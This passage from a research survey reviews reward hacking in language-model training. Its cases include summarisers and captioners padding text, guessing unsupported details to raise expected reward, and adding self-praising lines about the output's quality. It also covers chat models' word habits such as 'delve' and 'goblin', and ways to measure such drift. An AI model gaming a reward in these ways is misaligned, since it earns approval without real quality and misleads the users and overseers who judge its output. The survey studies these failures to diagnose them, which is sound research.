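Each penalty suppressed one shortcut and encouraged another, so measuring only copying would have made the last run look successful. Pham and colleagues instead changed the reward to credit only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across four models and five datasets, these changes cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and produced 46% more supported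 ones. Two language models that judged whole answers rated those from the trained models about the same as the untrained model's, so the main benefit was accuracy.

A reward for completeness instead encourages longer summaries. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise an AI agent's past work and rewards summaries from which hidden parts of the record can be rebuilt. Its reward includes a length penalty because the best way to preserve information is to keep most of the original. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a reward for staying on topic with a length penalty. Two of its authors read 200 summaries and found no excessive repetition of topic words.

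Rewards can also narrow the content of generated text without obviously changing its wording. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing user profiles that made the correct prediction about a user more probable. The profiles came to focus on users' activities and left out most of the information from other sources, which had little effect on the prediction.

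Large language models can now judge factual support without special training, but an older model trained for the task may do it better. Gehrmann tested several large language models, including GPT-5, on whether articles supported their summaries. The best had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.59 for the older model. Two of the large language models agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human raters did (73%). A second language model may therefore make the same mistakes as the first, so it may be a weak check on a summariser trained to score well with the first.

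### The three rewards side by side

The figures compare each trained model with its supervised counterpart. They cover the reward-only model for overlap, the model trained with the weaker KL penalty for factual support, and the largest final model for human preference. Empty cells mark effects the experiments didn't measure.

| Reward | Length | Copying | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
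| Overlap (ROUGE-L) | | | Readability 6.76 → 4.18 out of 10 | |
| Factual support | 21.7 → 17.7 words | Words found in the article 68.9% → 75.0% | Understandable 99.0% → 98.7% | Supported, according to raters, 27.3% → 56.6% |
| Human preference | 127 → 175 characters on news articles | Two-word runs from the post 48.9% → 46.0% | Higher coherence ratings | Higher accuracy ratings |

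## Rewards that pay for length

Training on human preference made summaries longer as well as better, so part of a gain in reward may come from extra text. Rewards lengthen text in two main ways. A reward model may learn that people usually choose longer answers, and then give credit for length itself. A coverage reward counts how many expected facts a text contains, so each extra phrase is another chance to match one. A longer text can tell the reader more, but both kinds of reward also give credit for padding or guesswork.

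### Judges biased towards length

People who compare two answers often choose the longer one because it covers more. The training data record the choice but not the reason, and a network can measure length far more easily than coverage, so it can learn to reward length itself. Even a small bonus per word can then make answers much longer.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, to measure how much of the gain came from length. Suppose 100-word answers score 1 on average and 200-word answers score 2, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward then rises from 1.2 to 1.8 even if answers of each length are no better than before. In their experiments, most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training with length as the only reward also reproduced most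 of the improvement in quality tests that came from training with reward models, which may mean that those tests also gave higher scores to long answers.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured one kind of padding in creative writing, a passage the model adds to explain how well its text meets the request. They trained two models from Qwen3-32B, each with a different reward. For the first, a reward model gave each text a single score. For the second, a language model critiqued and scored two texts at a time, and a text earned 1 if it beat a randomly chosen text from the same group and −1 otherwise. The table also includes a third model, trained on supervised examples. Jia and colleagues don't give the unit of length, so the lengths can be compared only as proportions.

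| Training | Mean length | Self-explanation | Everything else | Public writing benchmark | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1,872 | 417 | 1,455 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judgement | 1,292 | 58 | 1,234 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised examples | 1,251 | 125 | 1,126 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

Self-explanation made up 22% of the text in the single-score run and less than 5% in the pairwise run, and accounted for about three fifths of the difference in length between them. The single-score run had the highest score on the public benchmark, even though some of its outputs were unreadable. It ranked last of the three runs on the in-house test, which uses a reward model that agrees well with human ratings.

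Before training, the single-score reward model was more accurate than the pairwise judge. On one creative writing test, it agreed with human choices in 64.7% of pairs, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists exploitation.

The two runs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Comparing texts in pairs doesn't remove a length bias by itself, because a judge that favors the longer text still rewards padding. People compared the two methods only on models that had started from supervised training. They preferred the pairwise version for 28 of 166 requests and the single-score version for 18, and rated the rest equal. This difference could be due to chance.

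A judge can also be biased towards short texts. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image captioner using two different vision-language models as judges, one at a time. One judge had been trained partly on short captions written for image generators. With this judge, the captions kept shrinking until the captioner wrote only ":description". The other judge gave higher scores to long captions, and the captioner produced long passages with little connection to the image. A length penalty would have helped only in the second case.

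### Repetition in stories

A model can also pad a text of limited length by repeating phrases. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories of at most 1,024 tokens. Their baseline gave each story a single score against a whole rubric, a list of criteria for good writing.

In their own method, a frozen copy of the starting model compared stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was its share of wins. Training began with one criterion, whether the story followed the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always had half the weight.

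The starting model scored 11.5 on a standard measure of repeated n-grams, where lower is better. This rose to 13.6 under the single-score reward and fell to 7.5 under the pairwise one. Some of the single-score stories also contained strings of stray symbols mid-sentence. Whether repetition rose or fell depended on how the judge's opinion became a reward, even though both rewards concerned story quality.

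Training on any one criterion eventually stops helping, which is one reason to change the criteria. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion for 200 steps, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, which the covariance rule allows.

The ablations suggest that pairwise comparison improved quality more than the changing criteria did. On the main story benchmark, judged by a language model, the single-score method beat the starting model 57.5% of the time. Pairwise comparison on a fixed rubric raised the win rate to 69.6%, and adding the changing criteria raised it to 73.9%. With the changing criteria but no pairwise comparison, it was only 55.7%. The repetition scores cover only the two complete methods, so they don't show which change reduced repetition.

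Adding a KL penalty, the usual safeguard against reward hacking, cut the full method's win rate on this benchmark to 50.5%, no better than the starting model. The full method's stories were less repetitive, and three professional annotators preferred them to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

### Why coverage rewards encourage guessing

Coverage rewards have become common for detailed image captions, which run to hundreds of words. In CapRL++, a language model answers multiple-choice questions about the image using only the caption, and its accuracy is the main part of the reward. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

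Suppose each question has four options. If the caption omits the relevant detail, the answering model has to guess and is right about 25% of the time. If the caption includes a guess that is 40% likely to be true, the model is right about 40% of the time. Any guess more than 25% likely to be true therefore raises the expected reward. A false detail that no question covers does not lower the reward.

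When Yang and colleagues used this reward without a length term, captions kept getting longer, and more than 30% eventually exceeded the maximum length and were cut off. With the length term, captions settled at a stable length and did about as well on several video benchmarks, so a lot of the extra text had been padding.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On one set of videos, the trained model's captions covered 54.8% of the objects and related details in the reference descriptions, up from 29.9%. But the share of caption statements that matched the references or were otherwise acceptable fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. For every 100 reference details, the captions covered roughly 25 more and made roughly 15 more unmatched statements. Some of those statements are true details that the references leave out, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge occasional hallucinations. On a still-image test,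 coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factual accuracy rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, found a clearer conflict during training. When the reward counted only answered questions, correctness fell markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising. They therefore combined two rewards:

$$R=0.05\,R_{\text{complete}}+0.95\,R_{\text{correct}}$$

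The completeness reward is the share of questions that the caption answers. For the correctness reward, a vision-language model splits the caption into separate claims and checks each against the picture. The reward is the average of the results. Tang and colleagues weighted the rewards unevenly because hallucinations are sparse.

Averaging over claims can still encourage padding. If one of five claims is false, the average is 0.8, and adding five obviously true claims raises it to 0.9 even though the false claim is still there. Tang and colleagues check at most five claims per caption. This reduces the benefit of adding safe claims, but it may also leave most of a long caption unchecked.

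Each reward was tested alone on a benchmark of pictures that contain text. The first column gives the percentage of questions that a model could answer from the caption, and the second gives a score for freedom from hallucination.

| Training | Questions answered | Freedom from hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
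| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

The correctness reward alone made captions slightly more accurate but much less informative, just as a reward for factual support had led summarisers to leave out details. Together, the rewards improved both measures. However, the hallucination score across nine datasets rose only from 70.2 to 70.6, too small a change to support Tang and colleagues' claim that hallucination fell significantly. Another vision-language model judged the new captions better overall than the starting model's, but this may reflect its own biases.

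### Where long captions go wrong

Average scores don't show which part of a caption has deteriorated. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) broke detailed human descriptions into separate claims. A language model then marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in a generated caption, and identified any sentence that supported or contradicted it. A sentence that neither supported nor contradicted any claim counted as generic.

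In all six captioners, contradictions were most common in the middle half of the caption, where models add finer details, and generic sentences were most common in the last quarter. In three of the six, the last quarter contained fewer contradictions than the first, so accuracy did not simply decline as the caption went on. Many captioners had run out of details and ended with remarks about a calm or nostalgic atmosphere, which can hardly be false.

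Hu and colleagues built a reward called PAGER around these findings. Each supported claim adds its weight to the reward, each contradicted claim subtracts half its weight, and missing claims have no effect. Correct fine details in the middle half earn a 30% bonus. Generic sentences in the last quarter and excessive length both reduce the reward.

Under the basic rule, a guess raises the expected reward if its chance of being true is above one third, a stricter threshold than the 25% for a four-option question. The bonus lowers this threshold to 28% for fine details, so it could have encouraged guessing. But it reduced the share of contradicted sentences from 42% to 36% in the second quarter and from 41% to 34% in the third.

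The table compares PAGER with its starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, a supervised captioner and CapRL, the predecessor of CapRL++. Lengths and facts come from the same 400 images. The number of facts per caption is an estimate from the two averages before it. For the votes, five volunteers each picked the best of three captions for 100 images.

| | Starting model | Supervised | CapRL | PAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
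| Tokens per caption | 257 | 131 | 475 | 412 |
| Facts per 100 tokens | 5.46 | 6.27 | 3.20 | 3.43 |
| Facts per caption, estimated | 14.0 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| Last quarter: supported sentences | 29.0% | 29.6% | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| Last quarter: contradicted sentences | 29.8% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Last quarter: generic sentences | 41.2% | 43.7% | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| First-choice votes | – | 4.0% | 18.2% | 77.8% |

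PAGER's captions had more supported sentences and fewer contradictions near the end than the starting model's, and contradictions in the middle also became rarer. Hu and colleagues' figures imply that the share of contradicted sentences across the whole caption fell from about 37% to 32%. But the captions were at least 60% longer, so the number of contradicted sentences probably rose by 40% or more. The share of sentences doesn't reflect this increase, but a measure such as CHAIR's share of captions with any invented object would penalise it.

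The endings became slightly more alike. Among pairs of sentences from the last quarter, the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 68%, and a measure of overlap between texts rose from 0.19 to 0.24. Hu and colleagues didn't match the sentences for length, which may explain part of the change. In their printed example, PAGER's caption for a photograph of an arcade machine ends with a second list of the textures and colours, a remark that no people are present, and a statement that the caption contains no speculation. This last statement resembles the self-explanation in Jia and colleagues' experiment because it describes the caption's merits instead of the picture.

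Simple ways of discouraging generic endings can replace them with false ones. In one variant, Hu and colleagues gave claims more weight the later they appeared in the caption. In the last quarter of the caption, the share of generic sentences fell to 30.7%, but the share of contradicted sentences rose to 29.1%. PAGER's penalty applies only to vague sentences, and a specific sentence earns credit only if it matches a claim.

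### How length penalties differ

During development, Hu and colleagues found that training on coverage alone led the captioner to repeat or reword details with a high weight. Each claim counts only once, but a second wording may be another chance for the judge to recognise it. A length penalty dealt with the problem, though a fixed limit then cut too much from captions of complicated pictures. They therefore made the limit depend on the number of claims *N* in the human description:

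$$R_{\text{length}}=-0.05\,\log\bigl(1+\max(0,\;L-512-100N)\bigr)$$

Here *L* is the caption's length in characters. A picture with 20 claims has a limit of 2,512 characters, and the penalty grows as follows.

| Characters over the limit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 |

If the 20 claims have equal weight, each supported claim adds 0.05 to the reward before any bonus. The first 100 characters over the limit therefore cancel out almost five supported claims, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 characters over cancels out less than one. This formula strongly discourages exceeding the limit slightly but does little to shorten captions already far beyond it.

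CapRL++ uses a length reward that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls in a straight line to 0 at 3,072. This prevents runaway growth but doesn't encourage conciseness, because padding doesn't lower the reward until a caption passes 2,048 tokens. All the captioners in Hu and colleagues' comparison averaged under 500 tokens, so this reward would hardly have affected them.

Neither formula depends on the meaning of the extra words or discourages captions that are too short. The length term in CIDEr-D penalizes captions that are too short as well as too long, but it requires a reference caption of a suitable length. PAGER's limit also requires a human description, though only during training.

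### When longer text is an improvement

Longer text is an improvement if it gives readers more of what they need and that benefit outweighs the added errors and reading time. PAGER's extra length is hard to justify by the number of facts alone. On the first image set, its captions were 60% longer than the starting model's but contained about the same number of facts. On a second set, they were 85% longer and contained about 16% more facts. These fact counts are rough estimates, and they don't measure how important the facts are or how clearly they are expressed.

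The volunteers strongly preferred PAGER's captions to CapRL's longer ones, so length wasn't all that mattered to them. But they were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers, and the starting model's captions weren't among their choices. A language model chose PAGER over the starting model by 133 to 6 on the first image set, excluding ties. No people compared these two, so it is unclear whether they would have found the extra 155 tokens worthwhile.

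A more direct test is to shorten the text. Yang and colleagues' length term produced shorter captions with about the same benchmark results, so the removed text had contributed little to those tasks. The equivalent test for stories or chat answers would be to remove the suspected padding and ask people to compare the two versions.

The right length also depends on the use. Yang and colleagues trained other vision-language models on captions from a model trained with their method. These models averaged 59.9 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 when the same pictures were paired with an existing set of detailed captions. Hundreds of words about a single photograph can be useful for training a model, but a person who listens to a description because they can't see the picture may prefer three accurate sentences.

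## Word habits of chat assistants

Chat assistants overuse certain words even in replies of ordinary length. The best-known example is "delve", which became much more common in scientific writing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Training on human preferences is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. In 2026 OpenAI traced a later habit, frequent mentions of goblins, to one reward. That explanation has stronger support, although most of the evidence comes from the company's unpublished data.

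### Which words chatbots overuse

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that had probably spread through science because of chatbots. They used 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and worked in three steps:

1. They compared each word's frequency in 2020 and 2024, and found about 7,300 significant increases. Starting from the largest, they discarded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones.
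2. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Comparing these with the originals gave a list of words that the model overused.
3. They kept the words that were on both lists.

The second step removed words such as "mash", which had become ten times as common in PubMed but which ChatGPT isn't known to overuse. Twenty-one words remained, including "delves", "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores". In PubMed, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. ChatGPT-3.5 used it 183 times per million.

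The habits changed from one model to the next. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but it used "underscores" 1,049 times, compared with 60 for ChatGPT-3.5. A fixed list of suspect words therefore goes out of date quickly.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly all the words that exceeded their trends were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", but in 2024 nearly all were words of style, and two thirds of those were verbs. From the excess of abstracts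 with at least one of these style words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

This estimate is too low because an abstract that would have contained the word anyway can't add to the excess. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for this. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% predicted from the older trend. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so a model had probably edited at least a quarter of that 67%. With a larger set of words, the estimated share of model-edited texts that month was 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

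Some of the increase may come from people who have picked up the words from chatbots. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" abruptly became more common in unscripted podcast conversations after ChatGPT's release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a chatbot's words after a short conversation with it. Holzwarth and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. Counts of published words can't show which stage of training led a model to favor these words.

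### Testing explanations for "delve"

Juzek and Ward tested whether ChatGPT simply repeats the word frequencies in its training data. OpenAI hasn't published those data, so they checked research preprints, news texts, Wikipedia and older PubMed abstracts instead. Most of the 21 words were far rarer in these sources than in ChatGPT's abstracts, although a few, such as "surpasses", were not.

They also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2: the base version, trained only to predict the next word, and the chat version, trained further on example conversations and human preferences. They measured how unexpected a text was to each version. The measure fell from 1.616 in the base version to 1.051 in the chat version on human abstracts, and from 1.633 to 0.886 on ChatGPT's. The later training had therefore moved Llama closer to ChatGPT's style in particular. Because both versions have the same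 architecture, it is unlikely to be the main cause. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the example conversations from that of the preferences, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other features of ChatGPT's prose.

Juzek and Ward tested human preferences directly by showing 201 people in India pairs of abstracts about the same research, one with several of the overused words and one without. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could be due to chance. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Instructing ChatGPT to include particular words may also have made the resulting abstracts worse.

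### A second preference experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 and had each version write a continuation. One was the base model and the other was Instruct, which has had further training, including on human preferences. Instruct used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, 29 times the base model's rate of 4.3. "Nuanced" rose by a larger factor, from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, but the base model's rate amounts to only one or two uses in 2.3 million words.

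Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves. Not all of these words reflect style, though. The list includes "radar", apparently because a few abstracts in the sample were about it.

For the preference experiment, they built pairs of abstracts as follows:

1. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 real abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set.
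2. They kept abstracts of 90 to 110 words that contained none of the 21 words from the first study, because participants might recognise those.
3. They scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of its words between the base model and Instruct, divided by 1,000. One "underscore" adds about 2.8 to the score.
4. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and used the 30 pairs with the largest gaps, with lengths matched.

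The word-rich abstracts scored 7.2 on average and the others 1.7. Two uses of "underscore" would produce a gap of that size, so the abstracts in a pair may have differed by only a few of the listed words.

Companies often hire annotators in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, 90% of them from Africa. They excluded nearly half for failing attention checks, rating too fast or completing too few pairs. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time. The share was 54.5% for pairs without "nuanced" and 46.6% for pairs with it.

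This result is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test, which finds the preference significant, treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They present a regression that accounts for these repeated ratings as confirmation, but its reported significance is for a difference from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The regression implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could be due to chance.

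A real preference of this size might not explain the whole increase either. It corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. By the odds formula, that difference would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by 2.6 at a β of 0.1 and by about 25 at a β of 0.03, so the effect depends heavily on this training setting.

Preferences could produce these word habits without reinforcement learning. Llama 3 learned from preferences through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen text in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO uses no separate reward model and doesn't sample new texts to score. In theory, it has the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning on a reward fitted to the same choices, so it can amplify the same preferences.

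### Other possible causes

Supervised examples can also create a word habit. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then asked successive versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, the same question. The base version never gave this answer in 199 valid replies. The share was 14% after supervised training, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million supervised examples. This weakens the argument from Llama, because Juzek and Ward had assumed that supervised instruction training doesn't contribute to overused words.

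The effect of reinforcement learning on word use also depends on the model's earlier training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked the word "wait", which had become more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning during training. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model multiplied the word's rate by about 2.5. When reinforcement learning followed supervised and preference training, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. In another experiment, training with GRPO erased a "wait" habit that supervised training had introduced.

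The prompt may also matter. In all their experiments, Juzek and Ward asked for scientific prose, a genre the models may associate with these words. They list this as a possible cause but didn't test it separately.

The role of the annotators is also unclear. According to one popular theory, "delve" is common in the English of countries where annotators live, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of English from around the world, but most of its national samples contain only about a million words, too few to measure a word that may occur once or twice per million. They later suggested that annotators might favour such words because they are young, or because they skim unfamiliar texts and take certain words as a sign of quality. Neither experiment compared different groups of annotators.

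The evidence is more direct for a Mandarin phrase meaning "not X, but Y", because researchers could test reward models and preference data. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. They then reversed the phrase to "Y, not X" in model answers and scored both versions with five reward models. In answers where the context didn't call for the contrast, three of the reward models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, and the fifth tended to score the reversed order higher.

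In two public preference datasets, the chosen answers were also 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the phrase. Peng and colleagues found that its density rose during supervised training in all five families of open models they examined, and again during DPO in the two families with a DPO version. Both stages may therefore contribute to the use of the phrase, and likewise of "delve", though only controlled retraining could establish how much.

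### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that the company could trace using its own rewards and training outputs. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin", which a safety researcher had noticed. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit may have begun earlier. OpenAI saw little cause for alarm at that stage.

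Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo, some users complained that "goblin" came up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI found that mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that instructed ChatGPT to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without the setting.

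The instructions alone could explain this concentration, since a model told to be playful may well use odd metaphors. But the metaphors were becoming more frequent from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

### The reward audit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't, and to check how each reward had scored them. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

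Comparing outputs for the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. If fantasy stories both mention goblins and receive high rewards, pooling them with programming questions would make the word seem to raise the reward more than it does. But two outputs for the same task can still differ in many ways. Creature metaphors probably occur in the more playful outputs, which this reward was meant to favour. The audit therefore shows that texts mentioning goblins received higher rewards, but not whether the word itself raised them. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the text again would show whether it did, much as Peng and colleagues edited a single phrase.

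The 76.2% is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's written account doesn't give the number of datasets. It could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210, and the first would be much weaker evidence. The account also omits the size of the difference in reward, which matters because training can greatly amplify a small difference.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also became more common without them. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions over the course of training. This is consistent with training having raised the words' scores in the softmax by a similar amount with or without the instructions, which would multiply their odds by a similar factor.

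OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is probably right, but another reward that favoured creatures under all instructions would have produced a similar pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish the two explanations, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

Supervised data provided another way for the habit to spread:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins.
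2. The model mentions goblins more often in its later outputs.
3. Developers use some of those outputs as supervised examples for further training.
4. The model learns the word from these examples as well, without the original reward.

OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These examples show that the habit could have entered through the supervised data, but OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase in these words came from it.

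### Repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without that setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction for Codex to suppress them.

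The increase in GPT-5.5 shows that removing a personality from the product doesn't undo what a model has learned from it. The April account gives no results for a model trained without the reward and on filtered data, which would be the most direct test of OpenAI's explanation. Even with such results, it would be hard to tell which change had worked.

OpenAI did not release the reward, the training outputs or the intermediate versions of the model, so outside researchers can't repeat the audit. It reported relative increases but no absolute rates. A 175% rise could take a word from one reply in a million to about three in a million, or from one in a hundred to about three in a hundred. OpenAI also didn't explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures.

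### An independent test of the spread

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested part of the explanation on small open models. They trained the models on answers that always contained "goblin", each time with one fixed set of instructions, then measured how often the word appeared under other instructions. Because the training was supervised, the experiment tests how the habit spreads but not the effect of a reward.

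The habit spread widely after training with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Llama-3.1-8B then used the word in 60.1% of replies under that instruction and 50.5% under others. After training with a playful mentor personality, which seems closest to Nerdy, the model used the word mostly under that personality, and the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points. Habits generally spread further when the training instructions left the model's internal state close to its normal one, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

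These results make the wide spread of "goblin" in ChatGPT a little surprising, since Nerdy was also a distinctive personality. The supervised data may partly explain it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to say "goblin" without any special instructions, then trained it again under a specific personality. The average gap fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Some of this drop is expected because the model had already learned to use the word generally in the first round, but goblins in GPT-5.5's supervised data could have had the same effect.

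Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain the habit. While Llama learned to say "goblin" as a helpful assistant, they added a KL penalty on changes to the replies it gave when it had no instructions. Llama then used the word in 64.0% of replies under the training instruction but only 6.1% under other instructions. A developer could use this method to confine a personality's habits to that personality without identifying the words in advance.

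### How the two cases compare as evidence

The table sets out what each explanation needs and the evidence for it.

| What the explanation needs | "Delve" and similar words | "Goblin" |
|---|---|---|
| The model overuses the word | Public counts for several models | OpenAI's relative figures and users' complaints |
| The reward or the annotators favour it | A 52.4% preference among people who stood in for annotators | An audit of the actual reward |
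| Its use rises during the training in question | Comparison of models before and after several kinds of training | Measurements during training |
| Its use falls when the cause is removed | No test | No published result for a retrained model |

The evidence on "delve" is easier to check than OpenAI's, but it doesn't include the preferences used to train ChatGPT. OpenAI's causal account is more convincing because the company could examine the actual reward, though readers have to trust its figures. Nobody has published the decisive experiment for either case, which would be to train the same model with and without the suspected cause.

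### Whether a harmless habit is reward hacking

A harmless habit can still count as reward hacking if it earns a higher reward without a matching gain in quality. OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless, perhaps even charming, and under the Nerdy setting the first goblin metaphor may be just what the user asked for. The hundredth is tiresome, but a reward that scores each reply separately can't account for repetition across conversations. A habit can therefore improve many individual replies and still make the assistant worse to use, and in that sense the Nerdy goblins probably count as reward hacking.

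The Nerdy reward didn't apply to other replies, so the goblins in those are better described as drift, a side effect of training for another setting. Under the stricter definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, even the Nerdy case is unproven, because OpenAI hasn't shown that overall quality fell below the starting model's.

Whether chat assistants' frequent use of "delve" is reward hacking depends on why annotators favored the word, if they did, and word counts can't show that. If annotators liked the word, the reward represented their taste accurately, and the problem is that other readers have different tastes. If they were skimming and took it as a sign of careful writing, the model could earn approval without writing more carefully, which would be reward hacking.

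A better test than frequency alone is whether each use has a purpose. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the context needs. Peng and colleagues applied a similar idea to 307 uses of "not X, but Y". They classed only four as wrong or misleading, but 52.8% as correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% in a small sample of 33 human uses.

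They also asked two language models to choose between each answer and a version with "not X" removed. When the context didn't call for the contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still preferred the original, with an average score of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. GPT-6.1 Sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.52. Neither model's preference was noticeably stronger when the contrast was needed. A policy trained on such a judge could therefore raise its reward by adding needless contrasts while keeping every sentence fluent and true. Peng and colleagues didn't ask readers how much the needless contrasts bothered them, so the loss of quality may be small.

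## Measuring drift automatically

Users and researchers noticed "delve" and "goblin" only after the models were in use. Developers can catch many such habits during training by running successive versions of a model on the same inputs and comparing a few counts. These counts show that the text has changed, but developers need other tests to tell whether it got worse and whether the reward caused the change.

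### Generating comparable texts

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a fixed set of inputs that training never uses.
2. Save the starting model and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from successive points in training.
3. Generate texts from each of them for every input, with the same prompt, sampling temperature and maximum length.
4. Collect several human texts for each input, and treat one person's text per input as if it came from another model.
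5. Calculate each measure for every checkpoint and for the human texts, using equal numbers of texts.

The decoding method has to stay the same because changing it alone changes the counts. In *Speaking the Same Language*, Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) report that the same captioning model used 756 different words for 5,000 test images under beam search and 839 under sampling, or 11% more.

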